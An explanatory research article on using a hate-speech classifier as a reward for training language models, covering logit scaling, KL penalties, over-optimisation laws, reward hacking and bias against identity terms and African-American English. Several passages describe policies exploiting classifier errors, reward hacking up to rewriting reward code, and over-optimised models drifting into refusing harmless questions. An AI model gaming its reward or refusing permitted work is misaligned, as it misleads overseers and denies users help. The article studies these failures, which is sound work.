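| "I do not hate you" | 4.62 | 4.41 | 0.21 | 0.99985 |
| "I hate you" | 4.71 | 4.43 | 0.28 | 0.99986 |
| "I hate you and want to kill you Roberta." | 4.31 | 3.98 | 0.32 | 0.99965 |

"I hate you" gets a reward 0.09 higher than "I do not hate you", and about three quarters of that difference comes from the average logit. So the effect occurs in the released classifier, but it is small. Across the five texts, the average logit varies by about half a point, while half the gap varies by about five points. A two-point gain from the average logit alone, as in the example above, may be rare or even impossible.

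The two logits probably tend to end up as near mirror images because each labelled text pushes them equally hard in opposite directions during training, and the classification head starts with small random weights. But five ordinary sentences are a very small sample. A policy in training writes thousands of texts and learns from the ones that score highest, and the pattern may not hold for those.

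In these examples, a growing gap is a much larger source of free reward. "I hate you" receives 1.6 points more than the mild remark about the film, although the classifier already gave the remark a 99.6 percent probability of being harmless. A developer could remove the average logit by using the gap as the reward, but the policy could still increase its reward by raising the classifier's confidence.

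### "Not hate" includes a lot of abuse

Hugging Face describes the Dynabench classifier as separating "neutral" text from "toxic" text, but its labels are "nothate" and "hate". Liu and colleagues also substitute "toxic" for "hate" when they write that a higher logit indicates less toxic output.

The "not hate" tricks that Dynabench annotators used in round 2 included profanity and abuse of individuals. Vidgen and colleagues give examples such as "you are a complete joke and no-one respects you, loser" and "he is such a waste of space. I hope he dies". Their definition of hate also excludes attacks on men, white people or heterosexuals. This reward gives a policy no clear incentive to avoid any of these, and the policy may even learn to write them in place of hate speech.

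This explains most of what confused the students. The one who posted the scores for "I hate you" asked how it could score higher than "I do not hate you", and somebody replied that the classifier was small and might not be very accurate. In *Potential Review Needed for Notebook Lab 3*, another student tried the toxic example from the course's video, a sentence starting with "You are", and got a "not hate" probability of 0.9999 and a reward of 4.70. But "I hate you" doesn't attack a group, so the classifier was right to call it "not hate", which looks like a mistake only to someone who expects a toxicity classifier.

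The scores make little sense as a reward for politeness. The death threat against Roberta scores 4.31, while a sentence saying that someone didn't like a film scores 3.11. Part of that difference may arise because the film sentence has a placeholder where the speaker's name should be.

The classifier still responds to some rudeness, because the public datasets in round 0 included toxicity labels. It gave the sentence about a "terrible, dumb and stupid" film a 74 percent probability of hate. The lab presents this as a correct detection of toxic text, but it is a false positive under the Dynabench guidelines. The annotators' list has a category for harmless complaints about objects, such as "this cup is totally rubbish". The reward therefore penalizes some rude sentences but not others, and a developer can't easily predict which.

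This is more likely to matter because of how the recipe chooses prompts. It uses Perspective to select them for toxicity, so many will contain swearing or personal insults but no hate speech. The policy then trains on continuing a lot of rude text, with a reward that mostly wasn't designed to discourage rudeness.

### Other ways to optimise against a classifier

PPO needs only one number from the classifier for each finished text, so the classifier can be a black box, like Perspective. But that number has to be meaningful over its whole range, because the policy learns from small differences as well as large ones.

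A simpler method is to have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the best score. This requires no training, and the classifier only has to rank finished texts. The probability, its logarithm and the gap between the logits all produce the same ranking, so a developer can use any of them. The raw logit for "harmless" can produce a different ranking. Given two texts with (harmless, hateful) logits of (3, −3) and (4, 1), it would favor the second, although the classifier gives that text a lower probability of being harmless (95 percent against 99.75). The method takes several times as much computation per answer, and it can't help when every answer is hateful.

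Developers can also use a classifier before training, to remove hateful documents from the data. They need a threshold and a classifier that uses little enough compute to run on an enormous number of documents. Scores far from the threshold don't have to be precise, because the filter only keeps or removes each document. False positives do lasting damage because the model never trains on the harmless documents they remove, some of which will be about the groups the filter should protect. However, the model never receives the scores, so it can't learn to exploit the classifier's errors.

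A third approach steers the model while it writes by changing the probabilities of the next token. The classifier then has to judge unfinished text, which the Dynabench annotators didn't write. Running a separate classifier on every possible next token would also be far too slow, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of them at each step.

GeDi, a method from 2020, avoids this with a second, smaller language model that has learned to write both toxic and non-toxic text. At each step, one run of the small model lets GeDi compare how likely every token in the vocabulary is in the two kinds of text. GeDi uses Bayes' rule to turn each comparison into a probability of "non-toxic", then raises the larger model's probabilities for tokens with a high score.

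PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) uses a small classifier that takes the language model's internal activations as input. Before each token, PPLM calculates which change to the activations would raise the classifier's score for the desired label, and shifts them slightly in that direction. The classifier must therefore be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how small changes in its input affect its score, and it must be built for that particular language model.

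Neither method can use the Dynabench classifier as released, though a developer could train a suitable replacement on the same data. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) applies a more recent form of steering, which uses a reward model, to GPT-2 Large and Llama 2. Steering leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so developers can adjust its strength or switch it off, but it requires extra computation for every text generated.

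## What optimisation does to the classifier's errors

A classifier that labels 95 percent of texts correctly can still be a poor reward signal if training makes the language model produce more of the texts that the classifier mislabels. The model receives the same reward for a harmless text as for a hateful one that the classifier mistakes for harmless.

Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher reward still means better text. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) sorts the related problem of reward hacking into six categories, from padding an answer to rewriting the code that computes the reward. A policy that writes 30 tokens for a hate-speech classifier has no access to any code, so it can change only its wording.

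### What remains after filtering

The simplest way to optimise against a classifier is to discard every text it flags. Imagine a model whose outputs are 10 percent hateful, and a classifier that misses 5 percent of hate and flags 7 percent of harmless text, as the Dynabench classifier did on HateCheck. Out of 1,000 outputs:

| | Passes | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 5 | 95 | 100 |
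| Harmless | 837 | 63 | 900 |

Filtering cuts the share of hateful texts from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent (5 in 842), a large improvement. But this classifier can't detect any of the remaining five, so applying the filter again would remove none of them, and testing the filtered texts with the same classifier would find no hate.

Filtering also changes the mix of hate that remains. In rounds 2 to 4 on Dynabench, the target models missed 18 percent of threats and 46 percent of animosity, which is implicit or subtle abuse. If a model wrote equal numbers of each, threats would make up half of the combined total before filtering and 28 percent afterwards.

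### How far a KL penalty lets the policy move

Training by reward is a gradual version of filtering, in which texts become more or less likely depending on their scores. The KL penalty limits how far this goes, and it is possible to calculate where training would end if it ran for long enough. At that point, making one text likelier at the expense of another brings no further gain, so the adjusted reward, r − β × log(π / π_ref), must be the same for every text. Solving for π gives the optimal policy, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write in an equivalent form:

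π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y is a continuation, π_ref(y|x) is the probability of that continuation under the reference model, and r(x, y) is its reward. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

If one text's reward is g points higher than another's, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e^(g/β):

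| Difference in reward | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point, the most that two probabilities can differ | 2.7 | about 150 |
| 1.6 points, the gap in raw logits between "I hate you" and the mild remark about a film | 5 | about 3,000 |
| 6 points of raw logit | about 400 | about 10 trillion |

When the reward is a probability, a β of 0.2 limits the factor to about 150. The same β hardly restrains the policy when the reward is the raw logit, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

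The formula also shows why a developer needs to know more than the error rates. The 842 texts that passed the filter can serve as a starting point, assuming that the 837 harmless ones all receive the same raw logit as their reward. With β at 0.2, the share of hate stays at 0.6 percent if the five hateful texts receive that same logit, falls to 0.004 percent if theirs is one point lower, and rises to 47 percent if it is one point higher.

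A one-point gap between two passing texts is not unusual, as the 1.6-point gap in the table shows. Whether optimisation removes the remaining hate or spreads it depends on how the classifier ranks missed hate against harmless text. Accuracy and F1 don't measure this ranking, because they depend only on which side of the threshold each text falls.

### Lowering the score and raising it

The errors a policy can exploit depend on the direction of training. A developer who wants less hate trains the policy towards a low hate score, which rewards hateful text that the classifier misses. But the policy can usually get a low score more easily with bland or off-topic text, because the original model already writes plenty of it.

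*Let the Models Respond* contains a possible example. The prompt is a racist insult about the looks and voices of black people. After training with the Dynabench reward, Falcon 7B generates a response that praises the insult as a "remarkable piece of prose" and adds that "We are all brothers and sisters". Perspective gives this response a toxicity score of 0.32, against 0.88 for the original model's response. The paper lists it as a successful detoxification. The response is less toxic, but it compliments a racist statement and never disagrees with it. A copy of Falcon that the researchers had fine-tuned on replies to hate speech generated a response that described the statement as offensive and scored 0.13. A single response can't show how common this is, or that the reward caused it.

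Work on other rewards has found similar drift. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) names overcautious and redundant answers as typical results of training too long against a learned reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a task in which a model should answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The main kinds of hacking in this task are refusing harmless questions, inventing visual evidence and giving every answer in the same template. A hate-speech classifier wouldn't penalise any of these, because none is hateful.

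Automated safety testing instead rewards text that the classifier scores as hateful, so the errors it rewards are false alarms. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* that the Dynabench classifier gave toxicity scores of 0.72 to 0.96 to exchanges in which the model under test had refused, while Llama Guard scored them near zero. These are four published examples rather than a measured rate, but a tester relying on the Dynabench classifier would have recorded each refusal as a failure.

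*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) reports the same weakness in neural toxicity classifiers generally. Its optimiser found text that fooled the classifier but was not what the researchers were looking for, so they scored individual words instead.

Neither result shows that detoxification fails. When the goal is a lower hate score, a false alarm reduces the policy's reward for a harmless sentence, so the policy wrongly learns to avoid some harmless sentences rather than produce more hateful ones.

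### The measurements of 2022

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a policy's text throughout training, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by picking the better one in each. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's text.

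The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, then peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found a formula for the gold score R under each of two methods. The first is best-of-n, which keeps the best-scoring of n answers. The second is reinforcement learning with PPO:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

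reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gain per unit of distance shrinks as d grows, at a rate set by b. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so a policy could move further from its starting point before quality fell.

By calculus, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Quality would return to its original level only at d = 4, a divergence of 16, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions were correct up to n = 60,000.

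#### Why quality falls

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. When a policy raises its proxy score, the share of the gain that is real is:

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, and true quality still rises as long as the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in true quality to text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data. This is dataset shift again, but here training the policy causes it.

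#### How this applies to a hate-speech classifier

Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on answers written by the policy itself, an advantage the Dynabench classifier has not had. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) points out that Perspective, which it uses as a detoxification reward, learned from comments on online platforms rather than from the policy's output.

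Removing hate also leaves less room for improvement than training a model to answer questions better. Answers can nearly always be improved, but most continuations contain no hate to begin with. If one output in a hundred is hateful, removing all the hate improves only that one. The raw logit can keep rising long after the hate is gone, so the useful part of training may be short.

### What later work has changed

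Gao and colleagues found that more training data made a proxy more robust, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues have since supplied one. With M comparisons in the proxy's training data and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

√min(log M, K)

While the KL limit K is small, it restricts how much the policy can improve. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the labels don't contain enough information to identify better answers, and moving further risks over-optimisation. So the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles that logarithm, from 6.4 to 12.6. If the formula is taken literally, 500 times as much data justifies twice the KL divergence and yields roughly 40 percent more improvement.

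Aouad and colleagues tested this over the same range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold score when the labels were clean, and about 95 percent when a third of them were wrong. A plain logarithm fit nearly as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, and name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

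In their theory, only labels relevant to the prompt count. The Dynabench classifier's training texts are very different from a policy's continuations, so the effective amount of data may be much smaller than the total.

Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With quality measured by GPT-4's preferences, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fit the results of these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. A developer who trains on pairs ranked by a hate-speech classifier, without using its score as a reward, should probably expect quality to peak and then fall.

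#### Whether a KL penalty protects against extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this depends on how the largest errors are distributed. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, extreme errors are so rare that making them common requires a large KL divergence. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty keeps improving the text.

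Extreme errors are more common when the error distribution is heavy-tailed. If the classifier gives one strange text a reward of a million, a policy that writes it once in 10,000 attempts gains 100 points on average without changing the other 9,999 texts. Kwa and colleagues proved that under heavy-tailed error, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence close to zero and no improvement in quality.

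They then found that scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. The few published raw logits from the Dynabench classifier also show no sign of extreme values, lying between about −3 and 5. A bounded reward, such as a probability, rules out this failure.

The reassuring half of the theory is harder to apply because it assumes that a reward model's errors are unrelated to quality. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice. It certainly fails for a hate-speech classifier, whose errors are concentrated in particular kinds of text, such as animosity.

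### Measurements with hate and toxicity classifiers

The direct evidence is thin, and most of it shows improvement. *Let the Models Respond* reports the clearest test of the Dynabench classifier as a reward, because Perspective, a different classifier, judged the results. The table shows the share of toxic completions for 5,549 toxic prompts:

| Model | Before training | After training with the Dynabench reward | After fine-tuning on replies to hate speech |
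|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Toxicity fell by about a fifth to a quarter. On a harder set of prompts, it fell from 0.22 to 0.16 for RedPajama but only from 0.14 to 0.13 for Falcon. Toxicity also fell when measured with a classifier other than the one used as the reward, so the policies had not merely learned to get higher scores from the reward classifier. The improvement may be small partly because the reward targets hate, while Perspective measures rudeness in general. The experiment measured the models only before and after training, so it can't show whether longer training would have helped or made things worse.

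*ZYN* (2023) tested the reverse arrangement. The reward came from the language model Flan-T5's answer to the question "Does this text contain toxic speech?", and the Dynabench classifier and a classifier trained on tweets were used to evaluate the output. After PPO training of GPT-Neo 1.3B and Pythia 410M, both classifiers detected less hate speech, so the benefit again extended to classifiers not used in training.

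In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), a model was trained on the judgements of a text-based toxicity classifier using DPO, a method that learns from pairs of answers. This lowered its toxicity rate from 0.23 to 0.11. Training instead on the signal from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, lowered the rate only to between 0.14 and 0.15, but left toxicity easier to detect from the activations than training on the text classifier did. Training against a text classifier may therefore make checks that rely on activations less reliable.

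A student project by Anand and Getzen (2024), *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, shows that a model can learn to score well on a fixed classifier with little internal change. They rewarded GPT-2 for positive sentiment, and its average sentiment score on new prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.80. Almost all of the changed weights kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their old values, where 1 means the same direction. The parts of the model that promote negative words remained but had less influence on the output. A developer therefore can't conclude from small weight changes that a policy's behaviour has hardly changed.

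Existing results make it likely that moderate training helps, but they don't show when the benefit peaks. A long run with the Dynabench classifier as the reward and people rating the text at every stage would settle that, but no one seems to have published one.

### Why human attacks may not prepare a classifier for a policy

The Dynabench annotators wrote 41,255 texts in all. Liu and colleagues' training run in *RL-IF* produced 19,200 scored texts, and a run 100 times as long would produce 1.92 million.

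Rare errors matter over this many attempts. Suppose the classifier badly overrates one in 10,000 of the texts the policy writes at the start. In 19,200 attempts, the policy has an 85 percent chance of writing at least one such text. In two million attempts, it would write about 200 even without learning from them, and PPO makes similar texts more likely each time one appears. The annotators faced a new classifier in each round, but the classifier in the TRL recipe never changes, so the policy can exploit the same weaknesses throughout training.

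The rules that kept the annotators' texts realistic and varied don't apply to a policy, which can repeat a phrase endlessly or produce text that no annotator would have submitted. In round 4, annotators still got nearly a third of their hateful texts past the Dynabench classifier, so the rounds had not eliminated even the errors that people could find.

However, a policy's search for the classifier's errors is less deliberate than this comparison suggests. An annotator tries to write hate that the classifier will miss, while a policy learns only from the texts it happens to write, so if it never writes subtle hate, it can't learn that subtle hate scores well. A strong KL penalty also keeps the policy's text close to ordinary human writing, where the human rounds probably help the classifier.

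Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to manipulate the reward deliberately, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that could do so. The small policies in published detoxification experiments are no more capable than the models Gao and colleagues used, so the warning applies mainly to anyone who uses the same method on a current frontier model.

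### When training stops before it reaches the errors

With a strong KL penalty or a short run, the policy may never move far enough from the original model to exploit the classifier. If the reward is bounded, the formula for the optimal policy limits how much more likely any text can become. When the reward is a probability and β is 0.2, the limit is about 150 times. A kind of text that the original model writes less than once in 15,000 attempts therefore stays below 1 percent of the output, however badly the classifier misjudges it.

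Kwa and colleagues give an example with a learned reward that has no such bound. They searched for sequences of tokens that the reward model overrated, and found some that a language model was extremely unlikely to write. A policy that produced the best of them 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the original model but gain only about 0.02 points of reward, too little to make up for the penalty.

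Short training has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so stopping halfway leaves the policy at about a quarter of the final divergence. In their experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early. At a given divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but no better gold scores. The penalty limited the damage from the proxy's errors but did not make the policy better at avoiding them. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

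A strong penalty has the drawback of preserving hate along with everything else. If the earlier model, whose outputs are 10 percent hateful, receives a reward of 1 for every text that passes the classifier and 0 for every text that it flags, the optimal policy at β = 1 still writes 4.4 percent hate. At β = 0.2, the share falls to 0.7 percent, and removing the penalty entirely would only lower it to the 0.6 percent that the classifier misses.

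## What human raters found, and who bears the errors

Researchers usually check a detoxified language model with another classifier, because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. The most detailed test with human raters is in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, where Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate text produced by methods that depend on toxicity classifiers. These methods were filtering and steering, not reinforcement learning, and the model was tiny by today's standards. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a policy trained with PPO, although in both cases a classifier's score determines what the model writes.

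### Three methods and 49 raters

Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three ways of making its output less toxic:

- **Data filtering.** They removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22 percent of the documents.
- **Output filtering.** The model wrote up to four continuations, stopping as soon as a separate classifier scored one below 0.01. If none passed, the filter kept the one with the lowest score.
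- **PPLM**, which shifts the model's internal activations as it writes.

They first measured the results with Perspective. The table shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a RealToxicityPrompts prompt scored above 0.5:

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier best result (GPT-2 with PPLM) | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Standard model | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
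| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Compared with the earlier best result, the combination lowered the chance of toxic output 6-fold on toxic prompts and 17-fold on the other prompts. The 17-fold figure is imprecise because it is based on a rounded number, 0.01. The two filters without PPLM did equally well on this measure.

Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 samples for each setting of the human test. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each sample, reading the prompt and continuation together and judging whether the continuation added to the prompt's toxicity. After "Poor people don't deserve to live", the ending "in nice houses" counts as toxic and "in squalor" doesn't, though neither phrase is toxic alone.

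Average human toxicity ratings fell along with the Perspective scores, and settings with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings too. So the methods reduced the toxicity that people perceived, not just the Perspective scores. 62 percent of the raters reported at some point that the rating work affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.

### False alarms in what remains

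The agreement did not hold for continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. Human raters found far fewer of them toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest measures, most were false positives.

Base rates explain part of this, since false alarms make up more of the flagged text as real toxicity gets rarer. There is also little evidence at the highest scores, since only three samples scored above 0.75 when all three methods were combined. The raters also often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, slightly below that of the Dynabench checkers in round 4, and the instructions didn't settle whether quoting toxic text or being rude about Nazis should count as toxic.

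False alarms were more common for some subjects than others. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1 percent of those from the standard model and 30.2 percent of those from the model trained with the strictest data filter. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9 to 11.7 percent.

The share could have risen by about this much without the filtered model writing about gay people more often, if other flagged text became ten times rarer and flagged text with the word "gay" stayed as common as before. One of the researchers checked 50 of these flagged continuations and judged 32 percent to be false positives and 34 percent toxic, with the rest unclear. But if a developer kept optimising against Perspective at this point, much of the effect would fall on text that mentions gay people, with little toxicity left to remove.

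Welbl and colleagues point out that stopping after a fixed number of tokens, as the TRL recipe does, can cut a word short and leave "ass" at the end, which a classifier may flag. For the human ratings, they avoided this by allowing up to 100 tokens and cutting the text at the end of a sentence.

### What the strictest filter cost

Data filtering made the model worse at predicting text. On LAMBADA, a test of how well a model uses information from much earlier in a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1 percent to 34.9 percent with the strictest filter. An unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters scored 41.9 percent. Some of this loss may come from training on 78 percent fewer documents, since the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the dataset's size from that of its content.

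People would not have noticed this from reading the output. Ratings for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt changed by at most four percentage points in any setting.

Welbl and colleagues measured how filtering changed the model's loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups. Loss is the average of −log(probability) over a text's tokens, so a higher loss means the model predicts the text less well. The standard model had almost the same loss on sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). After filtering, the loss rose for both, but more for women. It also rose more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. The largest increase was for text about Hispanic Americans, which the standard model had predicted best, so the filter had created a new weakness.

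### African-American English

African-American English (AAE), spoken mainly by Black Americans, has its own grammar and pronunciation. Welbl and colleagues compared tweets in AAE with tweets in "White-aligned" English. Perspective scored 27.9 percent of the AAE tweets above 0.5, against 15.4 percent of the White-aligned tweets. The standard model already had a higher loss on AAE (5.53 against 4.77), and data filtering widened the gap.

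They then used the tweets as prompts. The Perspective columns below give the chance that at least one continuation scored above 0.5, and the last two columns give the average human rating from 0 to 1, with its standard error:

| Model | Perspective, AAE | Perspective, White-aligned | People, AAE | People, White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
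| Strictest data filter | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |

Perspective scores both models' responses to AAE as more toxic, and the relative gap is larger after filtering. The human raters, however, found similar toxicity for both dialects. With only 100 samples per cell, their ratings can't rule out a small difference, but they don't support the automatic result. A developer who trusted the Perspective scores might detoxify further to close a gap that the raters didn't perceive, and further filtering would probably make the model even worse at AAE.

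In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) made a better-controlled comparison, because each AAE tweet in their test came with a White-aligned version of the same message. They detoxified a medium-sized GPT-2 in four ways: PPLM, GeDi, output filtering and further training on non-toxic text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Doubling the perplexity means the model gives the actual next token half the probability, on average.

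PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. GPT-2's perplexity was initially about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi's steering.

In the same study, crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts for each dialect. Every method lowered toxicity, but the continuations were consistently worse on AAE prompts than on White-aligned ones, especially at staying on topic. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for relevance only half as often on AAE prompts as on White-aligned ones. GeDi continued one AAE tweet with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

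Crowdworkers who don't know AAE may be poor judges of what fits an AAE prompt. They compared two continuations of the same prompt, which should reduce the problem. Welbl and colleagues' raters noticed hardly any loss of quality, but they were mostly rating continuations of ordinary web text.

#### What perplexity can hide or exaggerate

The ratio of 400 probably exaggerates the damage. GeDi can push the probability of a disfavoured token close to zero, and a few such tokens are enough to make perplexity enormous. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a setting a hundred times weaker for their main comparison. The preference for topicality halved, which is serious but much smaller than a 400-fold decline.

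With output filtering, the same measure can hide almost any bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a document of n tokens rises by at most:

−(log ε) / n

The reason is that filtering can reduce a document's probability to no less than ε times its old value, and the loss averages the logarithm of that reduction over all n tokens. Suppose a biased filter lets through only one in 100 million texts about female actors. For a 100-token document, the loss per token rises by at most 18.4 / 100, or about 0.18. The strictest data filter raised the loss on C4's least toxic documents by about the same amount, 0.17. A model could almost stop writing about a subject and still do well on this kind of test, so counting how often it mentions each group is a useful extra check.

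### From skewed labels to avoided subjects

Xu and colleagues trace the bias to two faults in the training data. First, identity words are correlated with toxic labels, even when every label is correct, because a lot of abuse targets minorities. Second, crowdworkers who are unfamiliar with African American English tend to mislabel it as toxic, and the classifier learns to do the same.

A small penalty can have a large effect when the classifier supplies the reward. Suppose kind sentences about gay people get a reward half a point lower than equally kind sentences about other subjects. With β at 0.2, the optimal policy divides the odds of writing them by e^(0.5/0.2), or about 12. If the original model mentioned the subject in 2 percent of its continuations, the trained policy would do so in about 0.17 percent.

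Similarly, if a reply in AAE scores lower than the same reply in standard English, the policy learns to answer in standard English, even when the user writes in AAE. But PPO doesn't remove documents from the original training data, so the policy may still understand the dialect better than a model trained on filtered data. Neither Welbl and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested this.

The Dynabench classifier should penalise identity words less than an ordinary toxicity classifier does, because Vidgen and colleagues' perturbations put the same words in both hateful and harmless sentences. There is less reason to expect an improvement for dialect, which the perturbations didn't vary.

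### A reward model that also learns identities

*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* responds to both studies by proposing Reinforce-Detoxify, which combines PPO with a less biased reward model. The researchers trained the reward model, a version of BERT, on six tasks at once. Two were to recognise toxic comments and identify the type of toxicity. The other four were to recognise which gender, religion, race or sexual orientation a comment mentioned. They hope that a model which learns about identities separately will be less likely to treat them as signs of toxicity.

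They trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and measured the benefit with Perspective. On toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 20 continuations scored 0.5 or more fell from 0.70 to 0.04. They repeated the test with harmless Wikipedia prompts about different groups, and also measured the perplexity of the continuations:

| Prompts about | Toxicity, GPT-2 | Toxicity, after PPO | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, after PPO |
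|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.52 | 0.022 | 71 | 78 |
| Men | 0.43 | 0.020 | 73 | 76 |
| European Americans | 0.37 | 0.018 | 84 | 83 |
| African Americans | 0.45 | 0.018 | 83 | 78 |
| Asian Americans | 0.37 | 0.034 | 81 | 79 |
| Latino Americans | 0.43 | 0.020 | 81 | 74 |
| Religions | 0.45 | 0.020 | 71 | 95 |

Toxicity fell steeply for every group, and the gap between African and European Americans disappeared. The main drawback was that perplexity rose by a third for religions. The size of that increase is uncertain, because the paper lists the same GPT-2 perplexity, 71.18, for both women and religions, which may be a copying error.

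It is harder to say whether the corrected reward was responsible, because the researchers didn't train a second policy with an uncorrected reward. They compared the two reward models only as classifiers. The six-task version had an F1 of 0.89, against 0.77 for one trained on toxicity alone. That is a large improvement in general accuracy, but it doesn't show whether false positives on identity words fell, because a model that recognises identities well could still use them to predict toxicity.

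These perplexity figures describe text the policy wrote, whereas Xu and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text written by people. A policy that avoids a group by changing the subject to something ordinary can have a low perplexity. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is "Two Asian girls are talking about", and the trained policy continues with a film, its studio and "the remaining key players in the project". This is a clear improvement on the original GPT-2, which continued with sex, drugs and violence, but it contains nothing more about the girls. No human raters assessed either model, so nobody knows how often the trained policy changed the subject in this way.

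The researchers also trained a policy without a KL penalty, and it started repeating itself. Given the same prompt about the two girls, it wrote a few words about success and the government, then a string of "cour cour cour". Even the normal setting, with a target KL divergence of 18, let the policy change a lot. If measured over a whole continuation, that divergence is about what picking the best of 180 million continuations would produce.

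### Reward models since 2025

Developers of current chat models usually rely on reward models trained on people's choices between two answers, rather than on a hate-speech classifier alone. These reward models can have similar biases. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of about 128,000 tokens, just above a fragment of computer code. In another, "blacks" scored about as low as "killers".

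Both words are odd answers to the question, and many people find them offensive as nouns, so a low score doesn't prove that the models would penalise a kind sentence about either group. But plenty of other odd answers scored higher. Christian and colleagues suggest that identity groups appear too often in the answers people reject as unsafe, the same sampling problem Xu and colleagues described for toxicity data.

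The evidence on dialect is more mixed. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate 1,843 test questions and their answers into AAE, then checked how often 17 reward models still preferred the better answer. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average. All 17 also gave higher scores to answers in standard English, even when the question was in AAE, so training on any of them would reward a policy for switching dialect.

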